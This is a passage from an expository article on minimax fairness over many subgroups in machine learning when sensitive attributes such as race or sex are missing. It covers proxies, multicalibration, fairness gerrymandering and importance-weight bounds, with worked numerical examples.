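# Minimax fairness over many subgroups when the sensitive attribute is unknown

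## Fair training without the sensitive attribute

Minimax fairness over many subgroups means training a predictive model to perform as well as possible for the group it serves worst, even when the data do not show who belongs to which group. A predictive model learns from past records, such as loan applications and whether the borrowers repaid, to estimate outcomes for new people. It can be accurate overall and still make far more mistakes about people of one race or sex. Most remedies compare the model's mistakes between groups and adjust the training to reduce the difference, so they require data on each person's race or sex. Researchers call these characteristics sensitive attributes, meaning that a model should not serve people worse because of them, and many data sets do not record them.

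### Why the attribute is missing

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, note that many large consumer-facing companies choose not to collect sensitive attributes from their customers. Developers of a speech recogniser may not know in advance which groups will need protection, as Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, also describe people who leave their gender out of health surveys because the question seems private or irrelevant, and job applicants who withhold it in fields dominated by the other sex because they fear discrimination. When people withhold information for fear of discrimination, a fairness check may miss those with the most reason to worry about unfair treatment.

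Law explains many of the remaining gaps. In the United States, Regulation B forbids lenders to ask credit applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB's) *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* makes exceptions mainly for mortgages, some small-business loans and self-tests in which applicants may decline to answer. An April 2026 rule, summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, removed liability for unintended discriminatory effects, but the ban on asking remains. In Europe, the AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, to find and correct bias. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended that permission to other developers and to organisations that deploy AI systems. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* allows such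 processing only if other data, including synthetic data, are inadequate for the job, and the organisation must keep the sensitive data from third parties and delete them afterwards.

### Average loss and small groups

Training a model means searching for the one with the lowest loss, a numerical penalty for error. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so that the mean loss is just the error rate. Average-loss training, also called empirical risk minimisation, picks the model with the smallest mean loss over everyone in the data. The group loss is the same mean taken over the members of one group only. If the groups do not overlap, group k makes up a share pₖ of the data, and its group loss under a model h is Lₖ(h), then the mean over everyone is

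L(h) = p₁L₁(h) + p₂L₂(h) + p₃L₃(h) + …

Each group therefore counts in proportion to its size. Suppose that 900 people out of 1,000 belong to one group and 100 to another. Lowering the larger group's loss by 0.01 lowers the mean by 0.009, while the same improvement for the smaller group lowers it by 0.001. A change that helps the larger group by 0.01 and hurts the smaller one by 0.08 still improves the mean, and average-loss training will make it. Here are three models that might be available, with invented figures:

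| Model | Loss, larger group (90%) | Loss, smaller group (10%) | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.140 |
| B | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.164 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

Minimizing average loss leads to A, under which the smaller group has five times the loss of the larger one. Hashimoto and colleagues call this combination of low average loss and high loss for a small group *representation disparity*. Their first example is speech recognition, where overall accuracy is high but error on minority accents is systematically high.

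Training that minimizes average loss can fail a group that makes up almost half the population. Hashimoto and colleagues use an extreme example to show how unstable such training can be. A model outputs a single number for everyone. Members of one group want −1, members of the other want +1, and each person's loss is the distance between the output and the number they want. If the groups are equal in size, every output between −1 and +1 has the same mean loss. If one group is even slightly larger, for example 51% to 49%, the mean loss is lowest at the number that group wants, which gives the 51% a loss of 0 and the 49% a loss of 2. If the loss were the squared distance, the best output would be close to 0.

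Repeated training can worsen unfairness, because people whom a service treats badly tend to leave and then supply no data for the next version. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier that was refit each round to the remaining users, with users leaving in proportion to the errors made about them. The two groups started with 1,000 users each and similar, high accuracy. Chance left one group slightly smaller, the next classifier fitted the other group slightly better, and after 500 rounds almost no data came from the shrinking group. Operators who did not record group membership would see only good average accuracy.

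### Minimax fairness and parity

Minimax fairness judges a model by its maximum group loss, maxₖ Lₖ(h), instead of its mean loss, and selects the available model for which this maximum is smallest. In the table that is model B, whose worst group loss is 0.20, against 0.50 for A and 0.25 for C. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) credits Martinez and colleagues with proposing the criterion for classification. Some papers express the criterion in terms of utility instead of loss. For example, *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) maximises the lowest utility of any group, where utility is a measure of accuracy, and calls the goal max-min fairness.

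Two models can have the same largest group loss but different losses on the other groups. Diana and colleagues (2021) therefore also study minimizing the mean loss while keeping every group's loss below a set bound. Setting the bound slightly above its lowest achievable value sometimes lowers the mean loss a good deal.

Much of the fairness literature has instead aimed at parity, meaning that some statistic is equal across groups, such as the error rate or the selection rate (the share of each group that the model approves, admits or flags). A known drawback of parity in error rates is that a developer can achieve it by making the model worse for the group it serves well, without helping anyone else. Model C has equal losses, but both groups are worse off under it than under B.

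The same holds in general. If a model gives every group the same loss g, its largest group loss is g, and the minimax model's largest group loss is, by definition, no higher. So every group's loss under the minimax model is at most g. If any group's loss is strictly below g, equalizing losses only adds error for that group. Diana and colleagues give the example of predicting which children are at risk of harm at home. Most or all of the families concerned may be disadvantaged, so raising the error for some of them to equalize losses takes nothing from the privileged.

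This argument is strongest where greater accuracy for one group does not harm another, as in medical diagnosis or face recognition. It is weaker where people compete for a fixed number of jobs or places, because the gap between groups may itself be harmful. Minimax fairness limits how badly the worst-served group fares but allows other groups to fare much better.

A low worst-group loss also does not imply equal selection rates. Suppose that 60% of the applicants in one group would repay a loan and 30% of those in another. A perfect model approves all the applicants who would repay and no others. Both groups then have zero loss, so no model could do better by the minimax criterion, yet the model approves one group at twice the rate of the other. Conversely, a lottery that approved 45% of each group would equalise the selection rates but be wrong about half the time in both groups. Someone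 concerned with how loans are distributed between the groups needs a different criterion. So does someone who thinks the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination, because loss only measures agreement with those outcomes.

### The debt to Rawls

The idea of judging an arrangement by its worst-off members comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, whose *difference principle* calls for maximising the welfare of the worst-off group. Hashimoto and colleagues treat predictive accuracy as a resource to distribute and present their work as a direct application of the principle. They also borrow Rawls's point about stability, that a minority that gets a fair share has reason to keep taking part. In their setting, taking part means using the service and supplying data.

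Their paper also acknowledges that the method inherits the objections to Rawls, including extreme risk aversion. Suppose a small group has a loss of 0.20 under model D and 0.19 under model E, while everyone else has a loss of 0.05 under D and 0.18 under E. Minimax fairness selects E, even if the small group is only 0.1% of the population, because the criterion ignores how much everyone else's loss increases as long as the small group remains the worst off.

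The economist John Harsanyi proposed an alternative, a utilitarianism with diminishing returns, in which a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. A crude version for models averages the squares of the group losses, so that high losses weigh disproportionately. With a 90/10 split, this rule ranks B above A (0.027 against 0.034), as minimax fairness does, but it ranks D far above E (0.006 against 0.033). These rankings seem reasonable. However, somebody has to choose how steeply the penalty rises, and a different choice can reverse the ranking.

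Another objection is that Rawls's worst-off group is an abstraction, whereas the people with a claim to justice are particular individuals or communities. This objection matters more for a method that finds the groups itself than for ordinary minimax fairness. A developer who names the groups beforehand has some reason for choosing each one, but a training procedure that searches for high losses may find a set of people with nothing in common except that the model is wrong about them. Hashimoto and colleagues leave the philosophical dispute open, but they call their own method unsuitable for decisions on loans, criminality or admissions, because the minorities it protects may not be the demographic groups known to have suffered from historical bias.

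Authors use the label "Rawlsian" for different rules. Wang and colleagues formalise Rawlsian fairness as minimising the variance of utility between groups, which is a parity rule. It would pick model C from the table, whereas minimax fairness picks B.

### Two ways to do without the attribute

Minimax fairness does not require the model to use the sensitive attribute when making predictions, which helps in fields such as credit and insurance, where the law may forbid that use. But computing a group's loss during training requires knowing who belongs to the group, and this information is missing when nobody recorded the attribute.

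The standard practice is to predict the sensitive attribute from other recorded features, and this prediction is called a proxy. A popular example in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which estimates a person's race from surname and address. It starts from the racial make-up of people with a given surname and then adjusts for where the person lives. Suppose 70% of the people with some surname belong to group X and 30% to group Y, and that the person lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in 10,000 of all members of X and 4 in 10,000 of all members of Y. Multiplying gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for X and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for Y. Rescaling these to add up to one gives a probability of about 37% for X and 63% for Y. The method assumes that surname and address are independent within each racial group.

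An analyst can then apply any of the usual fairness methods to the predicted groups. The predictions require outside data that link the attribute to surnames, addresses or other recorded information. A proxy tuned to minimize classification errors can still give a badly biased estimate of how a model treats the real groups.

The alternative is to protect a very large family of subgroups at once, without predicting the sensitive attribute. Each subgroup contains everyone who satisfies some rule on the recorded data, such as being under 30, living in certain postcodes and having repaid a loan. Training aims to minimize the model's largest loss over all these subgroups. If the people of a given race make up one of the subgroups, their loss cannot exceed that maximum, even if nobody knows which subgroup is theirs.

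Lahoti and colleagues proposed this for the case where the attribute is missing both in training and in use. They illustrate it with a plot of orange and green points, each with a positive or negative label. The developer sees the positions and labels but not the colours. A simple classifier could separate positive from negative points well within either colour, but one trained to minimise average loss over all the points makes more mistakes on the green ones. Those mistakes are mostly on positive points clustered near the bottom of the plot. A rule that uses only position and label can find that region, and giving it extra weight during training helps the green group.

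The method can work on real data only if group membership leaves some such trace in the data the organisation recorded. Lahoti and colleagues hypothesise that unobserved groups correlate with the recorded features and labels, as race does with postcode. In 2022 Diana and colleagues stated the method's premise more precisely, saying that if a good proxy for the sensitive attribute exists, it is already among the subgroups that the other features define.

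## Which subgroups the method protects

Minimax training over many subgroups protects people only through the subgroups in a chosen family, called the *subgroup class*. If no subgroup in the class matches people of a given race, their loss can be high while the maximum loss over the class stays low. A very large class contains subgroups on which no useful model does well, so the maximum loss is high for every useful model.

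### Membership as a computation

To specify a subgroup class, researchers fix a family F of functions. Each function takes a person's recorded data and returns 1 or 0. A subgroup S is *computationally identifiable* if some function f in F returns 1 for everyone in S and 0 for everyone else. Lahoti and colleagues let the function use the label as well as the features:

f(x, y) = 1 if and only if (x, y) is in S

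Here x is a person's recorded features and y is the label, the outcome to predict. Whether a subgroup is identifiable depends on F. If F contains every rule that combines up to two conditions on age, postcode and income, people under 30 in a particular postcode form an identifiable subgroup. Left-handed people form one only if some rule selects exactly them.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced *multicalibration*, a condition on predicted probabilities, such as the chance that someone repays a mortgage. Such predictions are *calibrated* on a group if, among members who receive a probability of 30%, about 30% repay, and likewise for every other value. Calibration on a large group can hide differences within it. If half the members of a community are certain to repay and the other half certain not to, predicting 50%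 for everyone is perfectly calibrated on the community but hurts those who would repay. Requiring calibration on each half separately rules this out, provided that some function of the recorded data can tell the halves apart. Multicalibration requires approximate calibration on every sufficiently large set in a given class at once.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues tie the sets to functions because, once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always find a set of people who did better than predicted. The algorithm may have overlooked their potential, or they may have been lucky. The paper therefore requires accuracy on the sets that someone could have identified efficiently from the data beforehand. Sets defined by a combination of four attributes or by a small decision tree qualify, but a random set doesn't, because describing it more or less requires listing its members. At its largest, F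 could contain every function that a computer can evaluate efficiently. The sets may overlap, and their rules need not mention any sensitive attribute, so the idea can be used when nobody recorded one.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Working independently, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, arrived at a similar proposal from a different worry, that a model can be fair on each attribute and unfair on their combinations. Take a population with two races, blue and green, and two sexes, in which all four combinations are equally common. A classifier approves blue men and green women and nobody else:

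| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Green | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In a population with two races, blue and green, a classifier can reject both races at equal rates and both sexes at equal rates while rejecting every blue woman and every green man. Kearns and colleagues therefore require fairness on every subgroup that a family of functions can define from the protected attributes.

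The example is about approval rates, and it needs a small change to show a problem for minimax fairness. In the original, the true labels are coin flips unrelated to race or sex, so the error rate is 50% in all four cells. If instead everyone would repay, the error rate is 0% for blue men and green women and 100% for the other two cells, while men, women, blue people and green people each have an error rate of 50%. The maximum error rate over those last four groups is therefore 50%, but it rises to 100% when combinations of race and sex are included.

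This happens with real data too. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained linear classifiers on four data sets about crime, bar exams, school performance and income. Classifiers with equal false positive rates across each protected attribute taken singly often still had markedly unequal rates on subgroups that combined several attributes. The tests used the training data, so they show that standard training produces such patterns in a given data set, but not how well the patterns carry over to new people.

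Both lines of work define subgroups on recorded features, including protected ones, and neither minimises a worst-case loss. Kearns and colleagues minimise the average error subject to a limit on unfairness. For approval rates, the limit applies to the subgroup's share of the population multiplied by the gap between its rate and the overall rate. A subgroup of 1% with a gap of 50 percentage points therefore counts the same as a subgroup of 50% with a gap of one point. Since this is a parity rule, a classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies it perfectly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues aim for calibration and prove that, for any set of predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose mean squared error is at most slightly above that of the best one in the set. Lahoti and colleagues combine subgroups defined by functions with the minimax objective.

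### From named groups to every large subset

Subgroup classes in the literature range from a handful of groups to practically every set of people.

The smallest collections of subgroups contain groups that the developer names, such as men and women. Diana and colleagues (2021) use such groups, as does *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020). Named groups may overlap, and minimax training on them needs a record of membership only while the model is being trained. Training a separate model for each group would require non-overlapping groups and knowledge of each person's group whenever the model is in use.

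Subgroups can also be defined by simple rules on features. One common kind is the *conjunction*, a list of conditions that must all hold, such as being a woman and being over 60. Ten yes/no features give 59,049 conjunctions, since each feature can be required to be yes, required to be no, or ignored. A *linear rule* gives points for features and includes everyone whose total reaches a threshold. Every conjunction can be written as a linear rule. For example, a rule that gives one point for being a woman and one for being over 60, with a threshold of two, selects women over 60. Some linear rules, such as "at least two of these three conditions", are not conjunctions. Kearns and colleagues used linear rules in their experiments. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) mainly use conjunctions, because a linear rule may combine several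 partial subgroups, while a conjunction identifies one disadvantaged subgroup that an organisation can then help. They also point out that protecting fewer subgroups restricts the classifier less and may leave it more accurate.

The class is larger when the functions can use the label too, as in "people in this postcode who repaid". Lahoti and colleagues allow this. Their functions also return values between 0 and 1, so a person can partly belong to a subgroup.

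The largest class of subgroups in use contains every subset above a minimum size. Hashimoto and colleagues protect subsets of this kind in their work on repeated training, discussed earlier. So do Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2020) in *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, where group membership can depend in any way on the features and label.

| Subgroup class | Example | Used by |
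|---|---|---|
| Named groups | Women | Diana and colleagues; Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro |
| Simple rules on features | Under 30 and renting | Kearns and colleagues; Hébert-Johnson and colleagues; Němeček and colleagues |
| Functions of features and label | Under 30, renting, and repaid | Lahoti and colleagues |
| Every subset above a minimum size | The 20% of people with the highest loss | Hashimoto and colleagues; Martinez and colleagues |

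The classes in the table are not strictly nested. If the data don't include sex, there may be no rule on the other features that picks out women, and a class of simple rules then gives them no guarantee. A class of all subsets above a minimum share of the data covers women if they exceed that share. Adding subgroups to a class can't lower its largest loss, so limiting that loss over the larger class gives a stronger guarantee but is harder to achieve. Finding the subgroup with the largest loss can also be computationally hard, even among simple rules.

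### Subgroups that differ only in their features

Whether the functions may use the label matters more than the number of subgroups might suggest. Suppose a lender records one feature, whether an applicant owns a home. Owners are 80% of the applicants, and 90% of them repay. Renters are the other 20%, and 20% of them repay. The subgroups to protect are owners and renters.

A model that can give owners and renters different answers approves all owners and rejects all renters. Its error rate is 0.1 for owners and 0.2 for renters. No other answer would lower either rate, so minimax training cannot improve on this model.

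Now suppose the model has to give everyone the same answer. If it approves everyone, the error rates are 0.1 for owners and 0.8 for renters, for a mean of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. If it rejects everyone, they are 0.9 and 0.2, for a mean of 0.76. Average-loss training therefore approves everyone. Minimax training may randomise. If it approves each applicant with probability q, the error rates are 0.9 − 0.8q for owners and 0.2 + 0.6q for renters. The larger of the two is lowest when they are equal, at q = 0.5.

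| Model | Error, owners (80%) | Error, renters (20%) | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate answers for owners and renters | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Same answer for all, average-loss training | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Same answer for all, minimax training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Minimax training protects renters by predicting at random, with even odds, for everyone, which more than doubles the mean error. A model that can use home ownership does no worse for owners than average-loss training that gives owners and renters the same answer, and it does far better for renters than either average-loss or minimax training.

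The example generalises. For people with a given set of features x, the best prediction depends only on how often the label is positive among them. If that share is the same in every group, the same prediction is best for all the groups. Giving a group more weight in training makes some values of x more important but does not change the best prediction at any of them. *Blind Pareto Fairness*, by Martinez and colleagues, notes that subgroups defined only by the model's input features leave the optimal model unchanged.

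*Minimax Pareto Fairness* gives the mathematics for two standard losses, squared error and cross-entropy, assuming unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Suppose that training gives groups 1 and 2 the weights μ₁ and μ₂. Let cₖ(x) be how common the features x are in group k, and rₖ(x) the share of positive labels among the members of group k who have those features. The best prediction is

h(x) = [μ₁c₁(x)r₁(x) + μ₂c₂(x)r₂(x)] / [μ₁c₁(x) + μ₂c₂(x)]

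The value h(x) is a weighted average of the groups' label rates, r₁(x) and r₂(x). If the two rates are equal, h(x) equals that rate whatever the weights. The weights also don't matter when the features reveal the group, because then only one group is common at any given x. Groups therefore conflict only where they share feature values but have different label rates.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical records. Group P has 80 of them, of whom 56 (70%) repay, and group Q has 20, of whom 4 (20%) repay. Training to minimize average loss predicts the overall rate, 0.6, which gives a squared-error loss of 0.22 for P and 0.32 for Q. Raising Q's weight from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the prediction to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, which gives both groups a loss of 0.25. This is the minimax solution, and it differs from the average-loss solution even though the model is unrestricted.

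Subgroups can have unequal losses even when there is no conflict between them. In the home-ownership example, renters still have twice the error rate of owners because their outcomes are harder to predict from the one recorded feature, and only better features would reduce renters' errors.

### When average-loss training already suffices

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) prove in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* that average-loss training gives every group the lowest loss it could have, and so satisfies the minimax criterion, under two conditions. First, the available models must include functions that pick out each group from the features. Second, if *f* and *g* are available models and *a* is an available yes/no rule, the model that uses *f* where *a* outputs yes and *g* elsewhere must also be available. Models that give everyone the same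 answer do not qualify, but decision trees of unlimited depth do, since a tree can split on *a* first and then apply *f* on one branch and *g* on the other.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose average-loss training produced a model with a higher loss on some group than the best model for that group alone. A combined model that used the group's best model for its members and the original for everyone else would have a lower mean loss. Training could have chosen this combined model, so the original did not have the lowest mean loss.

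A version of the guarantee also covers groups that the features only partly reveal. If some available rule selects 60% of a group's members and nobody else, average-loss training does as well on those members as the group's own best model. The guarantee does not cover the remaining 40%.

When a sensitive attribute such as race is missing, subgroups can be defined by rules on the recorded features. The more these features reveal about race, the more plausible it is that such a rule covers a racial group, but the less a flexible model needs minimax training to serve that group well. Subgroups defined only by features are therefore most useful with restricted models, such as linear ones.

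Singh and colleagues tested the theory on 36 combinations of data set and grouping, comparing average-loss training with the 2021 minimax algorithm of Diana and colleagues. They used five types of model, from logistic regression to random forests and neural networks. For all five, the worst-off group's accuracy on held-out data was at most one percentage point lower under average-loss training than under minimax training. With log loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence, the tests supported the same conclusion for random forests, neural networks and linear support vector classifiers, but not for logistic regression or trees of depth 8.

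These results are weaker than they look. Showing that average-loss training is not worse than minimax training is a weaker result than showing that the two are equivalent, and on held-out data the equivalence tests failed for all five model types. Some of the minimax neural networks had very low accuracy, which the paper attributes to optimisation problems, so average-loss training was partly compared with minimax models that had not reached their optimum. The main experiments also gave the models the group as a feature, which guarantees the first condition. Singh and colleagues reran the comparison without that feature, and the results again favoured the theory for random forests and neural networks, but they describe this evidence as preliminary.

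### Subgroups that depend on the label

When subgroups may depend on the label, the argument that one prediction suits everyone no longer applies. In the example of the 100 identical records, a rule on features selects either all the applicants or none, so no feature-only class can protect group Q, but a function of the label can. Of the 100 applicants, 60 repaid and 40 did not. Giving each applicant who did not repay six times the weight of one who did makes the ratio of non-repayment to repayment 240 to 60, or four to one, the same as in group Q. Training on the reweighted data is equivalent to training on Q, even without any record of who belongs to it.

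The experiments in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* suggest how much the choice of groups can matter. One task was to predict from hospital notes which intensive-care patients would die, with eight named groups that combined age, ethnicity and the outcome itself. Average-loss training was right for 89.5% of patients overall but for only 19.0% in the worst-served group. Minimax training raised the worst group to 72.6% and lowered the overall figure to 76.2%. On census data about income, with men and women as the groups, minimax training with logistic regression raised the worst group's accuracy only from 80.5% to 81.0%. The two tasks differ in more than their groups, but the paper included the outcome in the group definitions because average-loss training performed poorly on patients who died.

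There is a serious objection to protecting groups that nobody could have picked out in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecast, made a year ahead, for ten winter days in two cities. It gives an 80% chance of rain each day in city A and 20% in city B, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecast was about as good as a year-ahead forecast could be, yet the mayor of A can complain that it greatly overstated the chance of rain on the days that turned out sunny. Kearns and colleagues make the more general point that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassified.

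The lender's applicants show what happens if the class is chosen without regard to this. Suppose the model can treat owners and renters differently, but must protect four subgroups, which are owners who repay, owners who default, renters who repay and renters who default. Approving every owner is now wrong for all the owners who default, who are 8% of applicants. If the model approves owners with probability q, its error rate is 1 − q for those who repay and q for those who default, so q = 0.5 minimizes the higher of the two. The same holds for renters. The minimax model therefore approves every applicant with probability 0.5, and the mean error rises from 0.12 to 0.5, even though the model can use every recorded feature. Methods that use the label therefore need some limit on the subgroups. Lahoti and colleagues limit how complicated the functions may be, while Hashimoto and colleagues and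 *Blind Pareto Fairness* set a minimum group size.

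## The argument that a good proxy is already in the class

Minimax training over a large class is meant to protect a racial group that nobody can pick out, because any good proxy for race would already be one of the subgroups. That argument has four premises:

1. The recorded features and labels carry a signal of the sensitive attribute.
2. Some function in the subgroup class captures that signal.
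3. A model with low loss on the subgroup that this function selects also has low loss on the real group.
4. Training reaches low loss on every subgroup in the class.

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) use similar reasoning in *Multiaccuracy*. Their method searches for subgroups on which an existing model's predictions are biased and corrects them. They report that it improves accuracy for unobserved groups as long as some features correlate with group membership. The amount of correlation needed depends on how loss on a subgroup in the class relates to loss on the real group.

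### From a stand-in to the real group

Suppose the real group and its stand-in, the closest subgroup in the class, each have 100 members and share 80. If the model is wrong about 15 members of the stand-in, an error rate of 15%, its error rate on the real group could be anywhere from 0% to 35%. It is 35% if all 15 mistakes fall on shared members and the model is also wrong about the 20 members of the real group outside the stand-in. It is 0% if all 15 mistakes fall on people outside the real group and the model is right about everyone in it.

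For any loss between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives

loss on the group ≤ (size of stand-in ÷ size of group) × loss on stand-in + share of the group outside the stand-in

The sizes of the stand-in and the real group matter as well as their overlap. If a stand-in of 300 people includes all 100 members of the real group, an error rate of 15% on the stand-in means 45 mistakes, and all of them could concern the real members.

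*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where records of group membership contain mistakes. It compares the recorded group with the real one by the *total variation distance* between their distributions over combinations of features and label. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If a model's error rate on the recorded group is below some limit, its error rate on the real group exceeds that limit by at most this distance. When the recorded and real groups are equally large, the distance is at most the share of real members who are recorded in another group. In the example above that share is 20%, so the bound is again 35%.

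These analysts can estimate the share of misplaced members from a small data set that contains both the true and the recorded group. If the record comes from postcodes, they can use census figures. A developer with no record of membership doesn't know which subgroup is the proxy, so can't estimate how far it is from the real group.

Kim and colleagues prove a bound for their own method that loosens quickly as the group shrinks. The group's error is at most 2(α + τ)/γ, where γ is the group's share of the population, α is the largest bias the search allows, and τ is how badly the best function in the class matches the group and its labels, averaged over the whole population. If the group of 100 belongs to a population of 1,000, γ is 0.1. A function that gets the labels right but selects the stand-in instead of the group is wrong about 40 people, the 20 it misses and the 20 it wrongly includes,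 so τ is 0.04. Even if α is zero, the bound is 80%.

However, counting shared members is often too pessimistic. The total variation distance depends only on how common each combination of features and label is in each group. If these frequencies match, the distance is zero even when the groups share no members, and any model that uses only the features has the same loss on both.

Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018), in *Proxy Fairness*, found an odd case of a proxy that worked without resembling the group it stood in for. They adjusted a classifier on Adult, a data set of incomes from the 1994 US census, so that within each group the share of people predicted to have high incomes matched the true share. Adjusting for sex reduced the average mismatch across five racial groups from 3.7 to 2.2 percentage points on test data, almost as much as adjusting for race itself (2.1). When the goal was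 to equalise the chance that a person with a high income receives the right prediction, adjusting for sex barely helped. They also show that a badly chosen proxy can leave both fairness and accuracy worse than no correction.

### Weights in place of members

The group's loss has an exact formula that does not involve overlap. It applies whenever the loss depends only on a person's features x and label y, as it does for any model that does not take the sensitive attribute as an input. If ℓ(x, y) is the loss and m is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, the group's loss is the mean of m × ℓ(x, y) over the whole population, divided by P(member), the group's share of the population.

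People with the same features and label have the same loss. It therefore makes no difference which of them belong to the group, only what share of them do. Replacing m by that share gives

group loss = mean of w(x, y) × ℓ(x, y), where w(x, y) = P(member given x and y) ÷ P(member)

The *weight function* w is never negative and averages one over the population. A weight of 3 means that a record is three times as common in the group as in the population. Statisticians call these ratios importance weights, and *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* (2021) describes how they are used to detect anomalies and estimate causal effects. In 2022 Diana and colleagues used the same step to write a group's error rate in terms of a proxy that takes any value between 0 and 1. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), a paper on measuring a finished model's disparities, also recommends using probabilities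 rather than yes-or-no proxies, because they retain more information.

To protect a group, then, the class needs only to contain the group's weight function. Nobody has to be able to tell who the members are. Suppose that a population lives in two areas:

| | People | Group members | Error rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | 200 | 60 | 30% | 3 |
| Area B | 800 | 40 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Both | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1 (average) |

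Members make up 30% of area A's residents and 10% of the whole population, so the weight in A is 30% ÷ 10% = 3. If membership is unrelated to error within each area, the model errs on 18 of the 60 members in A and 2 of the 40 in B, so the group's error rate is 20%, twice the overall rate. The formula gives the same answer: 0.2 × 3 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.20.

The error in the worst area, 30%, is a valid upper bound on the group's error, because the group's error is an average of the errors in the two areas. The bound is loose, at ten points above the true figure, but it holds even though area A matches the group poorly. In area A, 70% of residents are not members, and 40% of the members live elsewhere. The overlap bound is therefore uninformative, at (200 ÷ 100) × 0.30 + 0.40, or 100%.

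A class of yes-or-no functions can protect the group in the same way without containing w if, for every threshold, it contains the set of people whose weight is at least that high. The group's loss is a weighted average of the losses on those sets, so it can't exceed the largest of them. In the example there are two such sets, the whole population and area A. Everyone has a weight of at least 0.5, and residents of A have another 2.5. These two parts each make up half of the total weight (0.5 × 100% and 2.5 × 20%), so the group's error is half of 10% plus half of 30%, or 20%.

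The formula also covers a group that leaves no trace in the features and labels. Lahoti and colleagues caution that they can make no statement about improving the model for such a group. But the weight is then 1 for everybody, so the group's expected loss equals the average loss. Apart from chance, the model serves the group no worse, at least as judged by the recorded labels. More generally, if no record is more than k times as common in a group as in the population, the group's loss is at most k times the average.

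The requirement that the records carry a signal is less demanding than it first appears, because a weak signal limits how badly a model that uses only the records can treat the group. The larger danger is that the data contain a signal that no function in the class captures.

### Whether the class captures the signal

The two-area example assumed that membership is unrelated to error within each area. Suppose instead that the model approves every loan applicant, so it errs on those who default, 60 in area A and 40 in area B. Group members account for 45 of the defaults in A and 2 in B. The group's error rate is then 47%, far above the 30% of the worst area. The areas predict membership as well as before, but a class made up of areas no longer bounds the group's loss. The weight function now depends on the label. It is 7.5 for people in A who default, about 1.1 for people in A who repay, and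 0.5 for everyone in B.

According to Diana and colleagues, features alone are enough if the attribute and the label are independent among people with the same features. This condition holds whenever the features determine the attribute or determine the label, as in tasks that people do almost perfectly. In loan repayment, the features determine the label only if the lender can use them to foresee every default. When the condition holds, the ideal proxy is the probability of group membership given a person's features, but in general nobody can learn that from a data set of reasonable size.

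Functions that use the label avoid the problem, because the weight function is a function of the features and the label. Whether a particular class contains it, or something close to it, is an empirical question. For losses between 0 and 1, replacing the true weights with approximate ones changes the computed loss by at most half the average absolute difference between them, which is again the total variation distance. Suppose the best function available in the original two-area example gave A a weight of 2.5 and B a weight of 0.625. The training error under those weights would be 17.5%, and the total variation distance would be 10 points. The guarantee for the real group would therefore be 27.5%, while its true error is 20%.

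*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) reports an unsuccessful attempt to learn suitable weights on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with four groups. The researchers trained a small neural network to compute each photograph's weight from only the correct label and the probabilities predicted by a model trained to minimize average loss. They used the true groups to train the network to give each group a quarter of the total weight, but the totals did not converge to a quarter. This failure does not prove that no function of these inputs would work, and balancing four groups at once is harder than describing one of them. Still, the experiment suggests that a model's predictions and the label can leave out much of what distinguishes the groups.

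A fixed model's loss depends only on its prediction and the label, so to measure a group's loss it is enough to know how common the group is at each combination of the two. Wang and colleagues write their formula this way, with the noisy group record as a further input. Retraining changes the predictions, however, so weights that described the group's loss under the old model may not describe it under the new one.

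The choice of features also affects what a search can find. When Kim and colleagues audited a classifier that judged gender from photographs of faces, the audit worked better with image features learned without labels than with the classifier's internal representation. This may be because a classifier keeps mainly what it needs for its own task and discards details that would separate the people it classifies well from those it classifies badly.

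The same difficulty arises when a model has to work for a population from which nobody has data yet. What matters is again a ratio, here between how common each set of features is in the new population and in the old one. *HappyMap* (2023) protects against a whole family of such ratios at once and guarantees good estimates if the family contains the true ratio, a condition it introduces with the words "it is hoped". A developer who protects a large class of subgroups is in a similar position, because they cannot test whether the class contains the right function without some records of the attribute.

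### How well the records predict race and sex

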